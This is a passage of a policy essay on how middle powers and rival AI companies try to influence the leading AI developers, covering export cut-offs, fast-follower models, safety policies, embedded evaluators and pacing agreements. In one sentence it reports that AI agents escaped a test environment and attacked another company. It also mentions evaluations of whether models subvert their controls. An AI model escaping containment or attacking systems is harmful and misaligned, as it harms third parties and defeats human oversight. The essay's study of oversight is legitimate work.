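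Narayan himself was cautious. Anyone who relies on another country's technology, he said, must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

### An earned hearing or a courtesy

On the favourable reading, AISI's reputation strengthened Britain's case for access, and its relationship with developers survived an attempt to interrupt it. Starmer reportedly asked for an exemption from the export controls in June and did not get one, but a junior minister reportedly lobbied successfully for access in October. OpenAI gave AISI models both before and after the dispute, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind took Burnham's calls in November. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. These executives had other reasons to be polite to the prime minister of a large customer, but some of them do seem to value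 AISI's work.

On the unfavourable reading, AISI has access because the companies welcome it and the US government doesn't object. That government can end the arrangement with a request, and it has its own testers. The American centre already had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI by May, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some British officials feared Washington would gain sole control of frontier reviews. American non-profits also compete with AISI, and the leading companies' pledge to embed outside evaluators may bring in more competitors.

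In the bargaining model, the American centre can be a substitute despite its small budget if the leader thinks it is good enough. A White House that mainly wants to fix American systems before anyone else sees a model may prefer a smaller team it controls. The White House could also increase the centre's budget eightfold and still spend only about as much as Britain does.

Britain would find it hard to threaten to withdraw its expertise. If AISI refused to test a model, the developer would lose some free work and some credibility, but Britain would probably lose more, because it would no longer get early warning of what the model could do to British networks. A law that made testing a condition of selling in Britain would be a stronger threat, because the developer would risk losing the British market. But an expert quoted in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026) says companies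 have repeatedly threatened to pull their services from countries that regulate them. In the same article, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that British talent is "not enough" and that Britain must build technologies others depend on.

AISI may be hardest to replace as a tester that other countries trust. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. If American companies wanted to convince foreign governments that a model was safe, or the United States and China wanted someone to check an agreement between them, an American certificate might not be enough. AISI could then offer assurance that the American centre could not. For now this value is mostly potential, because Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" and officials who share his view have little use for an honest broker.

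The evidence about the White House better fits the unfavourable reading. AISI's work persuaded the companies to give it access, listen to it and let it have some influence over their safeguards, but the American government could still interrupt this for its own reasons. The evidence does not show that AISI's expertise is worthless as leverage, because Britain did regain some access, and Narayan would have had nothing to ask for if Britain had no testers.

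The order in which testers receive the next few models would be better evidence. If AISI starts work at the same time as the Americans, or gets a restricted model that Anthropic denies to every other foreign organisation, someone in Washington probably values its contribution. If it always waits until the Americans have finished, its access looks more like a courtesy. The terms of the October agreement would also help, since Britain may have offered something unrelated to testing in return for access.

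Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 will be another test. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, and AISI is to publish proposed standards for it. Trump opposes international guardrails of this kind, so his administration may have a political reason to restrict AISI again. If AISI kept its access while Britain pressed for the compact, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the October announcement.

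## The case for buying access instead of building

Most countries already buy their AI. Their companies subscribe to American models or download free Chinese ones, which requires neither a lithography industry nor a testing institute. Sceptics of building think middle powers should keep buying and work on getting better terms. They disagree about how to get those terms, and several also want middle powers to do some building.

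### What a second-rate model fails to buy

Sceptics argue that money spent on a second-rate national model brings neither independence nor attention. Its owner would still need American hardware. For example, Noetra, a Japanese venture backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that this leaves it exposed to American law.

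Users may not want the domestic model either. If banks and hospitals prefer American systems because they work better, losing access to those systems will hurt as much as it would have without a domestic model. A government could force them to switch, but that would make them less competitive every day to protect them in a rare emergency. Leicht thinks governments are prone to this mistake. In *Import Imperatives*, he says French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting logging in to a domestic substitute for Zoom, then give up and use the telephone.

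The leader can also ignore a weak model, because its owner would still take the deal on offer. A better model is hard to build because the standard it has to meet keeps rising. Brookings says five American technology companies will probably spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July, the EU invited bids for up to seven Gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion it hopes to attract from investors. Even the full €30 billion, spread over several years, is about a twentieth of what those five companies expect to spend in 2026.

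Leicht's more original argument is that a failing project can keep a government from changing course. A government that has ignored AI can still do so after a shock, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national champion is told that things are going well and waits another year, partly because admitting failure would look like abandoning local innovators. By the time the money runs out, it may be too late to negotiate good access. This is a strong argument against calling a modest project a frontier project, but a weaker one against supporting a modest company with realistic expectations, which Leicht would allow.

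### Committing to one superpower

The simplest way to buy is for a country to commit fully to the American or the Chinese system in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment and lower costs. Chatham House calls this alignment in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), and considers it rational for a country with acute security threats, little technical capacity or an already close relationship with a superpower. Britain made a comparable choice in nuclear weapons when it bought American missiles to carry its own warheads.

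Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as an example, calling it a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal. But the UAE had unusual assets to bargain with. The Atlantic Council estimates that the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. A country with less money and no spare electricity would probably get worse terms.

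Money may also not be enough if Washington comes to treat AI mainly as a weapon. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) compares that situation to sharing nuclear technology within NATO. An ally would have to be important enough that abandoning it would hurt the United States, and show that it could keep secrets, for example by running hardened data centres and enforcing export controls.

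An aligned country has few options if its patron's priorities change, and the rival bloc may shut it out. Chatham House therefore recommends "informed dependence". The country should get a written agreement on when the patron may suspend access, and keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems. It should also use its land, energy and market as leverage when it commits.

ECFR doubts this would be enough. It says even the special relationship between the United States and Britain began to erode when Washington used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation. A contract with Anthropic also could not have overridden the June order, though one with the US government might at least have obliged someone to consider the ally before the letter went out.

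### Contracts against three kinds of risk

Leicht published his case for importing AI in February 2026, four months before the cut-off. He had just co-written a report with Winter-Levy and others on how the United States might promote AI exports to its allies. He thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for a whole economy to depend on, because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He proposes that governments sign framework agreements with the main developers, covering the state's own use and the terms on which private firms buy. The technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest to this, he says, but it has stalled.

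He separates three risks because the remedies differ greatly in cost.

| Risk | What the exporter does | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gouging | Raises prices or stops offering the full-strength model | Software that works with several models, and data centre deals that do not tie the country to one developer |
| Pinching | Diverts scarce computing power to other customers or to training | Suppliers in several countries, and perhaps more domestic computing |
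| Cut-off | Ends access altogether | Secure domestic computing for national security, and a fast follower in an allied country |

It is hard to prevent an exporter from restricting access to AI, because nobody can stockpile AI as countries stockpile oil. An exporter can also claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. A buyer with its own data centres is safer, though it pays for them even in years when access isn't restricted.

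In February, Leicht described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. The US government imposed one in June. It lasted 18 days, which is consistent with his view that a cut-off harms the country imposing it, but the episode is evidence against relying on that harm to deter one. Buying from several developers also gives limited protection, since the US government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI that month. A customer of both would still have depended on the decisions of one government.

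### Using AI well

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* puts less weight on who supplies the model. It argues that a near-frontier model is good enough for most purposes, from shipbuilding to healthcare, and that the gains go to whoever fits it into existing work at scale. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation presents this as an advantage, describing middle powers as free from "a race they were never going to win".

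RUSI's guest authors propose a partnership between Britain and Canada. The two countries would jointly fund companies that turn AI into usable defence systems, buy and certify AI together, and share the work of testing it. They would also run joint wargames and make it easier for specialists to move between the two countries. A larger shared market might keep founders from leaving for San Francisco. However, much of this plan is military, and the authors concede that some military uses may need a model slightly faster than the enemy's, so their general argument is weakest for much of what they propose.

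Leicht thinks small differences between models will matter in civilian life too. High-frequency traders already pay heavily for an advantage of microseconds, and he expects more industries to compete on margins that thin. A government with weaker AI could be overwhelmed by legal challenges and regulatory filings written by other people's AI. Both sides are predicting how economies will change, and the importance of having the best model may vary by industry, since last year's model could serve a port very well but leave a bank exposed to hackers.

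Deployment could make a country richer without giving it any influence over the developers. Forethought, which published Davidson's essay on middle powers, suggests that the two are connected because a cut-off hurts the companies more when the country uses more frontier AI. But it also hurts the country more. A health service that reorganises itself around Claude cannot easily leave Anthropic, for which it is one customer among many. In Emerson's terms, each side depends more on the other, but the balance may still have shifted against the buyer.

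### Keeping the ability to leave

The obvious protection against this is portability, the ability to move work from one supplier's system to another's. Chatham House cites Japan, which combines American cloud services and models with domestic telecommunications firms and Japanese-language models for government. A country that combines suppliers in this way should require them to use compatible formats, set money aside and negotiate a replacement before it needs one. This takes considerable skill, because a country can become dependent on one supplier without noticing, as its data and staff training build up around that supplier's product.

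Brookings proposes applying the same idea through government purchasing. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, and 1% of that is €20 billion, twice the public money in the Gigafactory tender. If European, Japanese and South Korean governments promised a share of their orders to suppliers that met common security and portability conditions, companies could borrow against those promises, much as Airbus did with its launch orders. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings recommends using the security exceptions aggressively.

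Brookings only partly supports buying access. It also wants middle powers to share large training runs and computing centres, and to concentrate on AI for factories and infrastructure. It expects this to require several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's $500 billion. A government that chooses this plan because a frontier model is too expensive should check whether the plan would actually cost less.

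Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes using portability as a threat. If Washington restricted models or chips, a bloc of middle powers could move to open-weight models or to European chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard. The threat to switch models is fairly believable because open-weight models exist, but the threat to switch chips requires European chips that can do the work of Nvidia's.

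Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, sees a different way for "technological swing states" such as South Korea, Singapore and India to gain influence. Neither superpower can easily verify what the other's models can do, and even developers only partly understand their own. Technically capable states with good relations on both sides can delay their commitments, side with each power on selected issues, and offer standards or audits that both might accept. This resembles the honest-broker role some people imagine for Britain's AI Security Institute, and has the same weakness, because Washington would first have to want shared rules.

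Washington is also trying to make switching harder. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American group for AI supply chains, and about three weeks later went to Shanghai to become a founding member of China's rival organisation. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* quotes the State Department as saying that countries seriously engaging in a competing initiative cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica. Reuters has reported on a draft American letter, described by Brookings, that rules out "duplicative initiatives" without naming China. That wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

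### Rules as the price of entry

A country with a large market can also regulate what its people buy. Most middle powers have so far done this lightly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how the EU and 19 other jurisdictions deal with risk assessment, model testing, prohibited uses and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

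The percentage counts every provision equally, so it is a poor measure of their importance. One enforceable EU article may matter more to Anthropic than dozens of national strategies. The absence of testing duties outside the EU is more informative. Schwab and colleagues found that when these countries do deal with the models themselves, they mostly build bodies that can observe. Almost none of those bodies can act on what they find.

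The EU is counting on the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because running two systems would cost more. This worked for data protection because firms had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data. Schwab and colleagues cite opposing views on whether it will work for AI. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for European customers at little cost. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide.

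The disagreement is about what the rules require. Requiring paperwork gives Europe little say over the model, while requiring a change in training could affect every user in the world. But the stricter rule also gives the developer more reason to leave the market or ask Washington for help. Leicht thinks enforcement against the leading developers has become politically fragile. Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

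### Speed and the frontier premium

The best of these strategies depends on facts about AI that nobody yet knows. Winter-Levy and his co-authors reduce these facts to two variables: how fast the frontier advances and how much better the best systems are than the alternatives (the frontier premium). Each variable can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Developers have learned to prevent distillation and protect their research secrets, and more computing power keeps producing large gains. The American lead over China grows, Washington can ration access to the best American systems, and the favoured strategy is to hold a chokepoint. Buying access in the ordinary way would probably fail because the best models would not be on open sale.

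The other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Tiered Access would fit a large premium with slower progress. This would favour alignment and long contracts, since the models would be worth having and a buyer would have time to negotiate. Transform or Die seems to fit fast progress with a small premium, where almost everyone could get powerful AI and a country would suffer mainly if its institutions adapted too slowly. Slow progress with a small premium would be the best case for RUSI's approach, as countries could adopt AI for advantage and change suppliers when they liked.

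Winter-Levy and his co-authors note that the variables are connected and that the world may move from one scenario to another. A large premium makes access more valuable to the buyer, but it also gives Washington more to gain by withholding it. Leicht observed in his 2025 essay that if rivals can copy a model within a few months, restricting access to it achieves little. Access is therefore easiest to buy when the premium is small, which is also when the buyer gains least from it.

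### How far behind the alternatives are

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind the Americans. These estimates measure different things, so their differences do not show a trend. Leicht's figure for the leading open models in mid-2025 was also about half a year.

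The European and Canadian companies are harder to rank. Schwab and colleagues found that, according to outside estimates up to July 2026, neither Mistral nor Cohere had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold above which California law treats a model as a frontier model. Computing power is an imperfect guide to quality, but this suggests that a middle power's best alternative to American models is currently a Chinese one.

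The advantage to customers of using a frontier model instead of a follower's can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the frontier improves by one unit a month and the follower is four months behind, so its model is four units worse. If AI agents then help the leaders do research twice as fast, the frontier improves by two units a month, and a follower still four months behind is eight units worse. Staying only four months behind would also become harder if the leaders kept their best research agents for their own use.

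Restricted releases could also lengthen the lag. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. They distill American models, copy proven techniques, and sometimes benefit from leaks and espionage. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, their followers would have about six months' less new material to learn from. At worst for the followers, this would widen today's gap to about a year. ChinaTalk concludes more cautiously that delays would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it.

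The public might not notice, because it would be comparing Chinese models with six-month-old American ones. Selling new models only to approved customers would affect followers similarly, though those customers would know what everyone else lacked.

### Whether a fast follower is worth its cost

The dispute over fast followers is about whether a middle power should pay for a model that is deliberately second-best. Sceptics argue that the follower is unnecessary as long as Washington sells access to frontier models, because the country can buy something better. If Washington cuts off that access and frontier models are much more valuable than second-best ones, they argue, the follower is useless because it cannot replace what the country has lost.

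Leicht adds an economic objection. If following costs a fixed percentage of what leading costs, a follower will have to spend more as frontier spending rises. But most of the revenue may go to the companies with the best models. The follower's losses would then grow every year, and a government would have to cover them or let the follower fall further behind.

Supporters of a follower reply that it improves the country's fallback, limits what the leader can charge, and keeps skilled people at home. The first point answers the dilemma fairly well. In June, access closed and reopened within three weeks, a case the dilemma leaves out because it treats access as permanently open or permanently closed. During those weeks, a hospital with a model a few months out of date would have been much better off than one with no model. Leicht partly accepts this, since his own remedy for a cut-off includes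 a follower, such as Mistral, that European allies could share.

Suppose a ministry values a frontier model at 100 and a follower, which costs 10 to run, at 80. The follower would leave it 70 better off, so it will pay at most 30 for the frontier model. With no alternative, it might pay up to 100. If the frontier model's advantage grows and the follower is worth only 50, the limit rises to 60.

But free Chinese models already keep prices down for anyone willing to use them. If the Chinese model is the one worth 80, a slightly better domestic model worth 85 lowers the price limit only from 30 to 25. Brookings accepts that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for reproducing another general-purpose model. A domestic follower is worth far more to a defence ministry or power grid operator that will not run Chinese software. It would also become more valuable if China stopped publishing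 its models, which Leicht thinks could happen once other countries depended on them. Competition between American companies can also keep prices down, but it doesn't protect buyers when Washington restricts all of those companies.

The argument about skills is weaker. A country needs people who can evaluate foreign models, adapt them and move work between them, but it can train them on open-weight models without building its own. The strongest version of the argument is that nobody can restart an abandoned industry quickly, so keeping a small developer preserves the option of a larger project later. That option is valuable only if the country might actually choose the larger project.

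The sceptics must therefore assume that a model a few months old would be a poor substitute if access were cut off, or that someone else would keep supplying one. The supporters must assume that such a model would remain good enough for important work, that the country would refuse or lose the Chinese alternatives, and that following the frontier would stay affordable. Both sets could hold for different users in the same country, which suggests building a follower for a few sensitive services and importing models for everyone else.

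A very successful follower would certainly get attention. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht considered an open-weight developer that stayed four months behind the frontier. Washington would have four months to prepare its defences before every terrorist and hostile state had the same capability. The American companies, whose business depends on selling exclusive models, would have four months to earn their money before a free competitor arrived. These are reasons for the United States to obstruct the follower, and the follower's owners might bargain over the conditions of release. But that leverage would come from threatening the leader's security and income, and a weak ally might struggle to survive the response.

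### What a buyer can withhold

The main objection to buying is that a customer without any capability has nothing to withhold. It can ask for guaranteed access, but the dominant developer can decline, or promise access and later change its mind. ECFR and Leicht's frontier project both start from this worry.

The sceptics answer that a customer can refuse to buy, invest, supply electricity or grant permission to sell. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests buying large stakes in AI companies once they list on the stock market, and argues that much of what AI needs to create economic value lies outside the United States. A developer without access to foreign factories, laboratories and customers gains less from its model.

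Buying access gives a customer more influence over a company than over a government. A European boycott would have cost Anthropic money in June, but Anthropic already wanted to serve Europe. The boycott would have helped only if the company or its investors could then have persuaded the Commerce Department. A large shareholding has the same weakness, because shareholders cannot vote down an export control. A threat to stop buying also requires another supplier, so the customer's leverage depends on someone, perhaps in China, continuing to build a respectable alternative. Every buyer benefits from that competitor but would prefer another country to pay for it.

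Leicht concedes most of the objection. His import plan would need "a substantial buildup of domestic leverage", including positions at supply-chain bottlenecks and joint negotiation by several countries. Reed (2026), who interviewed him after the June cut-off, reports that his backup to a shared frontier model is for each country to ask what would stay scarce if intelligence became abundant, and to own some of it. Even then, the United States would have more leverage and a reason to start making the scarce thing itself.

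## How rival AI companies influence the leading one

Like governments, rival companies want to influence what the leading AI developer does, and they usually understand its work better than a ministry would. In 2023 the leader was OpenAI, with Anthropic well behind. Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning. So if Anthropic influenced OpenAI in 2023, it did so as a follower, whereas any influence in 2026 was more like that of a leader on a close second.

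### The argument for being at the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it built AI despite its worries mainly for research, because some dangers might appear only in the largest models and could not be studied without working with them. It admitted that building such models might speed up the technology it was worried about. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

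Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" in which its competitors copy its safeguards. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no names or figures, and he runs the company whose existence the argument justifies. The mechanism also depends on being an attractive employer, which is not quite the same as having the best model. Amodei thinks a company that is behind can also influence its rivals this way, but less strongly.

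Critics answer that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Amodei concedes this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic's strategy helps depends on whether rivals copying its safeguards lowers the risk more than the faster race raises it. Nobody has measured either effect, but suppose the industry would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without Anthropic. If copied safeguards cut that risk by a fifth, it falls to 8%. If the faster race then leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by a quarter, it returns to 10%.

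Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but questions Anthropic's motives, pointing out that it is preparing to list on the stock market and has boasted of a $30 trillion potential market. He also doubts that the leading company should decide how fast everyone goes. These are reasons to distrust Anthropic's influence, but they don't show that it has none.

### Copied safety policies and a loosened one

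The spread of written safety policies is the best candidate for a case where a follower changed a leader's behaviour. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities and a pause if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of their own. Meta released one in February 2025.

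OpenAI published its framework after Anthropic published its scaling policy, which fits imitation, but other pressures pushed the same way. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The idea of a scaling policy also came partly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and did not need a frontier model to think of it. Anthropic's example probably affected the form of OpenAI's framework and perhaps its timing. It is much less clear that OpenAI would have published nothing without that example, or that Claude's quality mattered much. Copying a published policy also commits a company to little, because it can rewrite its own version later.

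OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some safety commitments depend on their competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

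That change is fairly good evidence that rivals' capability affects a leading company's decisions. Anthropic's willingness to stop now depends on how close its competitors are, although none of them asked for this and some might have preferred the old promise. The influence also worked against caution. A government that funds another near-frontier developer in the hope of making the leaders more careful might make them less careful.

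### Responses to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow down in three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether the company does what it claims. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

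OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay the same day and pledged that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. The essay may have influenced OpenAI less than this quick response suggests, because Altman also said pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion there for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that a July essay by Demis Hassabis had prompted those talks.

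OpenAI had a more painful reason to agree. In July, hundreds of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei's essay probably explains why Altman made a pledge on September 12 and promised that kind of evaluator, but probably not his concern about safety. Three days later, Altman told a conference that companies should be able to improve their models safely on their own, and that he was "disappointed by how it's been framed" (The Straits Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI*).

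Meta, which trails both companies, accepted the evaluators but not the joint slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety without asking anyone else to do the same. He argued that each company had reason enough to be careful, because users would not want agents that ignored their instructions and companies were liable for harm. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he already considered outside evaluators normal practice at Meta, so Anthropic got Meta's agreement on something Meta says it was doing anyway. Zuckerberg also asked other companies to put most of their computing power into products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. There is no sign that this changed anyone's plans.

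### What the evaluators were allowed to see

The companies' later actions make their pledges easier to judge. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

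OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. Their work is narrower.

| Company | Evaluator | People or duration | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |
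| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training |

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, praises the choice of evaluators but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of employee-level access and may be a retreat from Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as "scoped". Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot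 with OpenAI* describes a review limited to one set of tests.

Another problem is that Goodfire may have a conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. More than 100 researchers and others have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

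It is also unclear which promise OpenAI was keeping. Its announcement cited the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the big AI companies had signed with President Trump in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points out that California had sued OpenAI that same week over its handling of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Anthropic may have made embedded evaluators respectable, but by November OpenAI had several other reasons to adopt a version of the idea.

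The evaluators may have had some influence too. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, and METR got the right to publish without approval. It probably helped METR that few organisations can do its work and that Anthropic had publicly promised an independent evaluator before agreeing terms with one.

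### Renting computers from a rival

A rival can also influence the leader by being its supplier. Anthropic rents a computing cluster from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, for $15 billion a year, based on the monthly price Leicht gives. xAI's models compete with Anthropic's, but its computers seem far more valuable to Anthropic than any help it could offer with model design.

A supplier of that size could in principle ask for more than money. If computing power is scarce, Anthropic would struggle to replace the cluster quickly, and its customers would get noticeably worse service. But xAI would lose the rent if it ended the contract, so it might find such a threat hard to carry out. xAI is not known to have asked for any change in how Anthropic trains or releases its models. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, despite the rivalry between their companies. The rental may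 have improved relations, but Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade and would probably have agreed with the essay anyway.

OpenAI treated another Musk company very differently. Cursor makes a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on August 28 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed November 12 as the date. OpenAI decided to give up these sales even though Cursor's many programmer customers ought to have made SpaceX a more important buyer.

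Personal hostility might explain the decision, since Musk and OpenAI have been in conflict for years, but an earlier case suggests that ordinary rivalry would have been enough. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another programming tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

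The product being sold may also affect whether a relationship between rivals lasts. A company that sells a competitor access to its models helps that competitor serve its customers and risks teaching it how to build a better model. Renting computers to a competitor also helps it compete, but reveals much less. A trailing company is therefore more likely to keep a relationship with a leader by selling it chips and electricity than by buying its models. Neither relationship has visibly given the trailing company a say in the leader's decisions about AI.

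### What several companies could do together

A company that stops development alone for safety reasons mostly changes which company leads. Several companies acting together have more options. They could agree on common standards and persuade large customers to insist on them, so the leader would have to comply or lose sales. They could pool their computing power to build a model that none could build alone, as Cohere and Aleph Alpha hope to do by merging. Or they could jointly refuse, for example, to supply the leader, buy from it or agree to a slowdown.

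No coalition of trailing companies is known to have changed a leader's decision in any of these ways. The main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, includes the leaders themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share safety research and information about threats, but the forum has no public power to stop any of them from releasing a model. The testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed would also be the leaders' own project. Hassabis wants it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, so it might eventually be able to discipline its members.

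Trailing companies, like a coalition of governments with its own frontier model, have the most bargaining power when the leader wants to slow down. If the leader halves its pace, a follower six months behind gains half a month every month and draws level after a year. A follower two years behind would need four years. The leader would therefore give up quite a lot to get the nearer company to slow down too, but very little to get the other to agree. This is the clearest way a better model gives a rival company influence, but it works only on a leader that already wants to be careful. A leader that intends to race would welcome a slowdown by its followers.

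Since Chinese developers are only months behind, an agreement among American companies to slow down would give the leaders limited time before they had to speed up again or persuade the Chinese companies to join.

### The gain from breaking ranks

Even companies that all want a slowdown may be tempted to cheat. Suppose two equal companies each expect a payoff of 50 if both race for a year and 60 if both go slowly, which makes a disaster less likely. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

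Detection can change this. Suppose the honest company starts racing again as soon as it learns that the other is cheating. The cheat earns 80 a year until then and 50 a year afterwards. If an evaluator exposes it after three months, it ends the year with 57.5, less than the 60 it would have had by keeping its word. If exposure takes six months, it ends with 65. With these numbers, the cheat comes out ahead only if exposure takes more than four months.

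This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement about pace, and why it matters that OpenAI's arrangements are temporary. Transluce may learn a good deal in six weeks, and Apollo in four months, but a company that wanted to cheat could wait until they left. Evaluators also need access to the right information. Anthropic does not show METR its model architecture, and it treats some information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A company might discover a much more efficient training method and get further ahead while its computers seemed no busier than before.

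Rival companies could not open their laboratories to each other without revealing their best methods. The obvious compromise is an evaluator who sees inside both and publishes only conclusions. This requires each company to trust people who also work inside its competitor. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Competition law

American law may forbid a joint pause anyway. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

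Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other companies stop work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a formal pact. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

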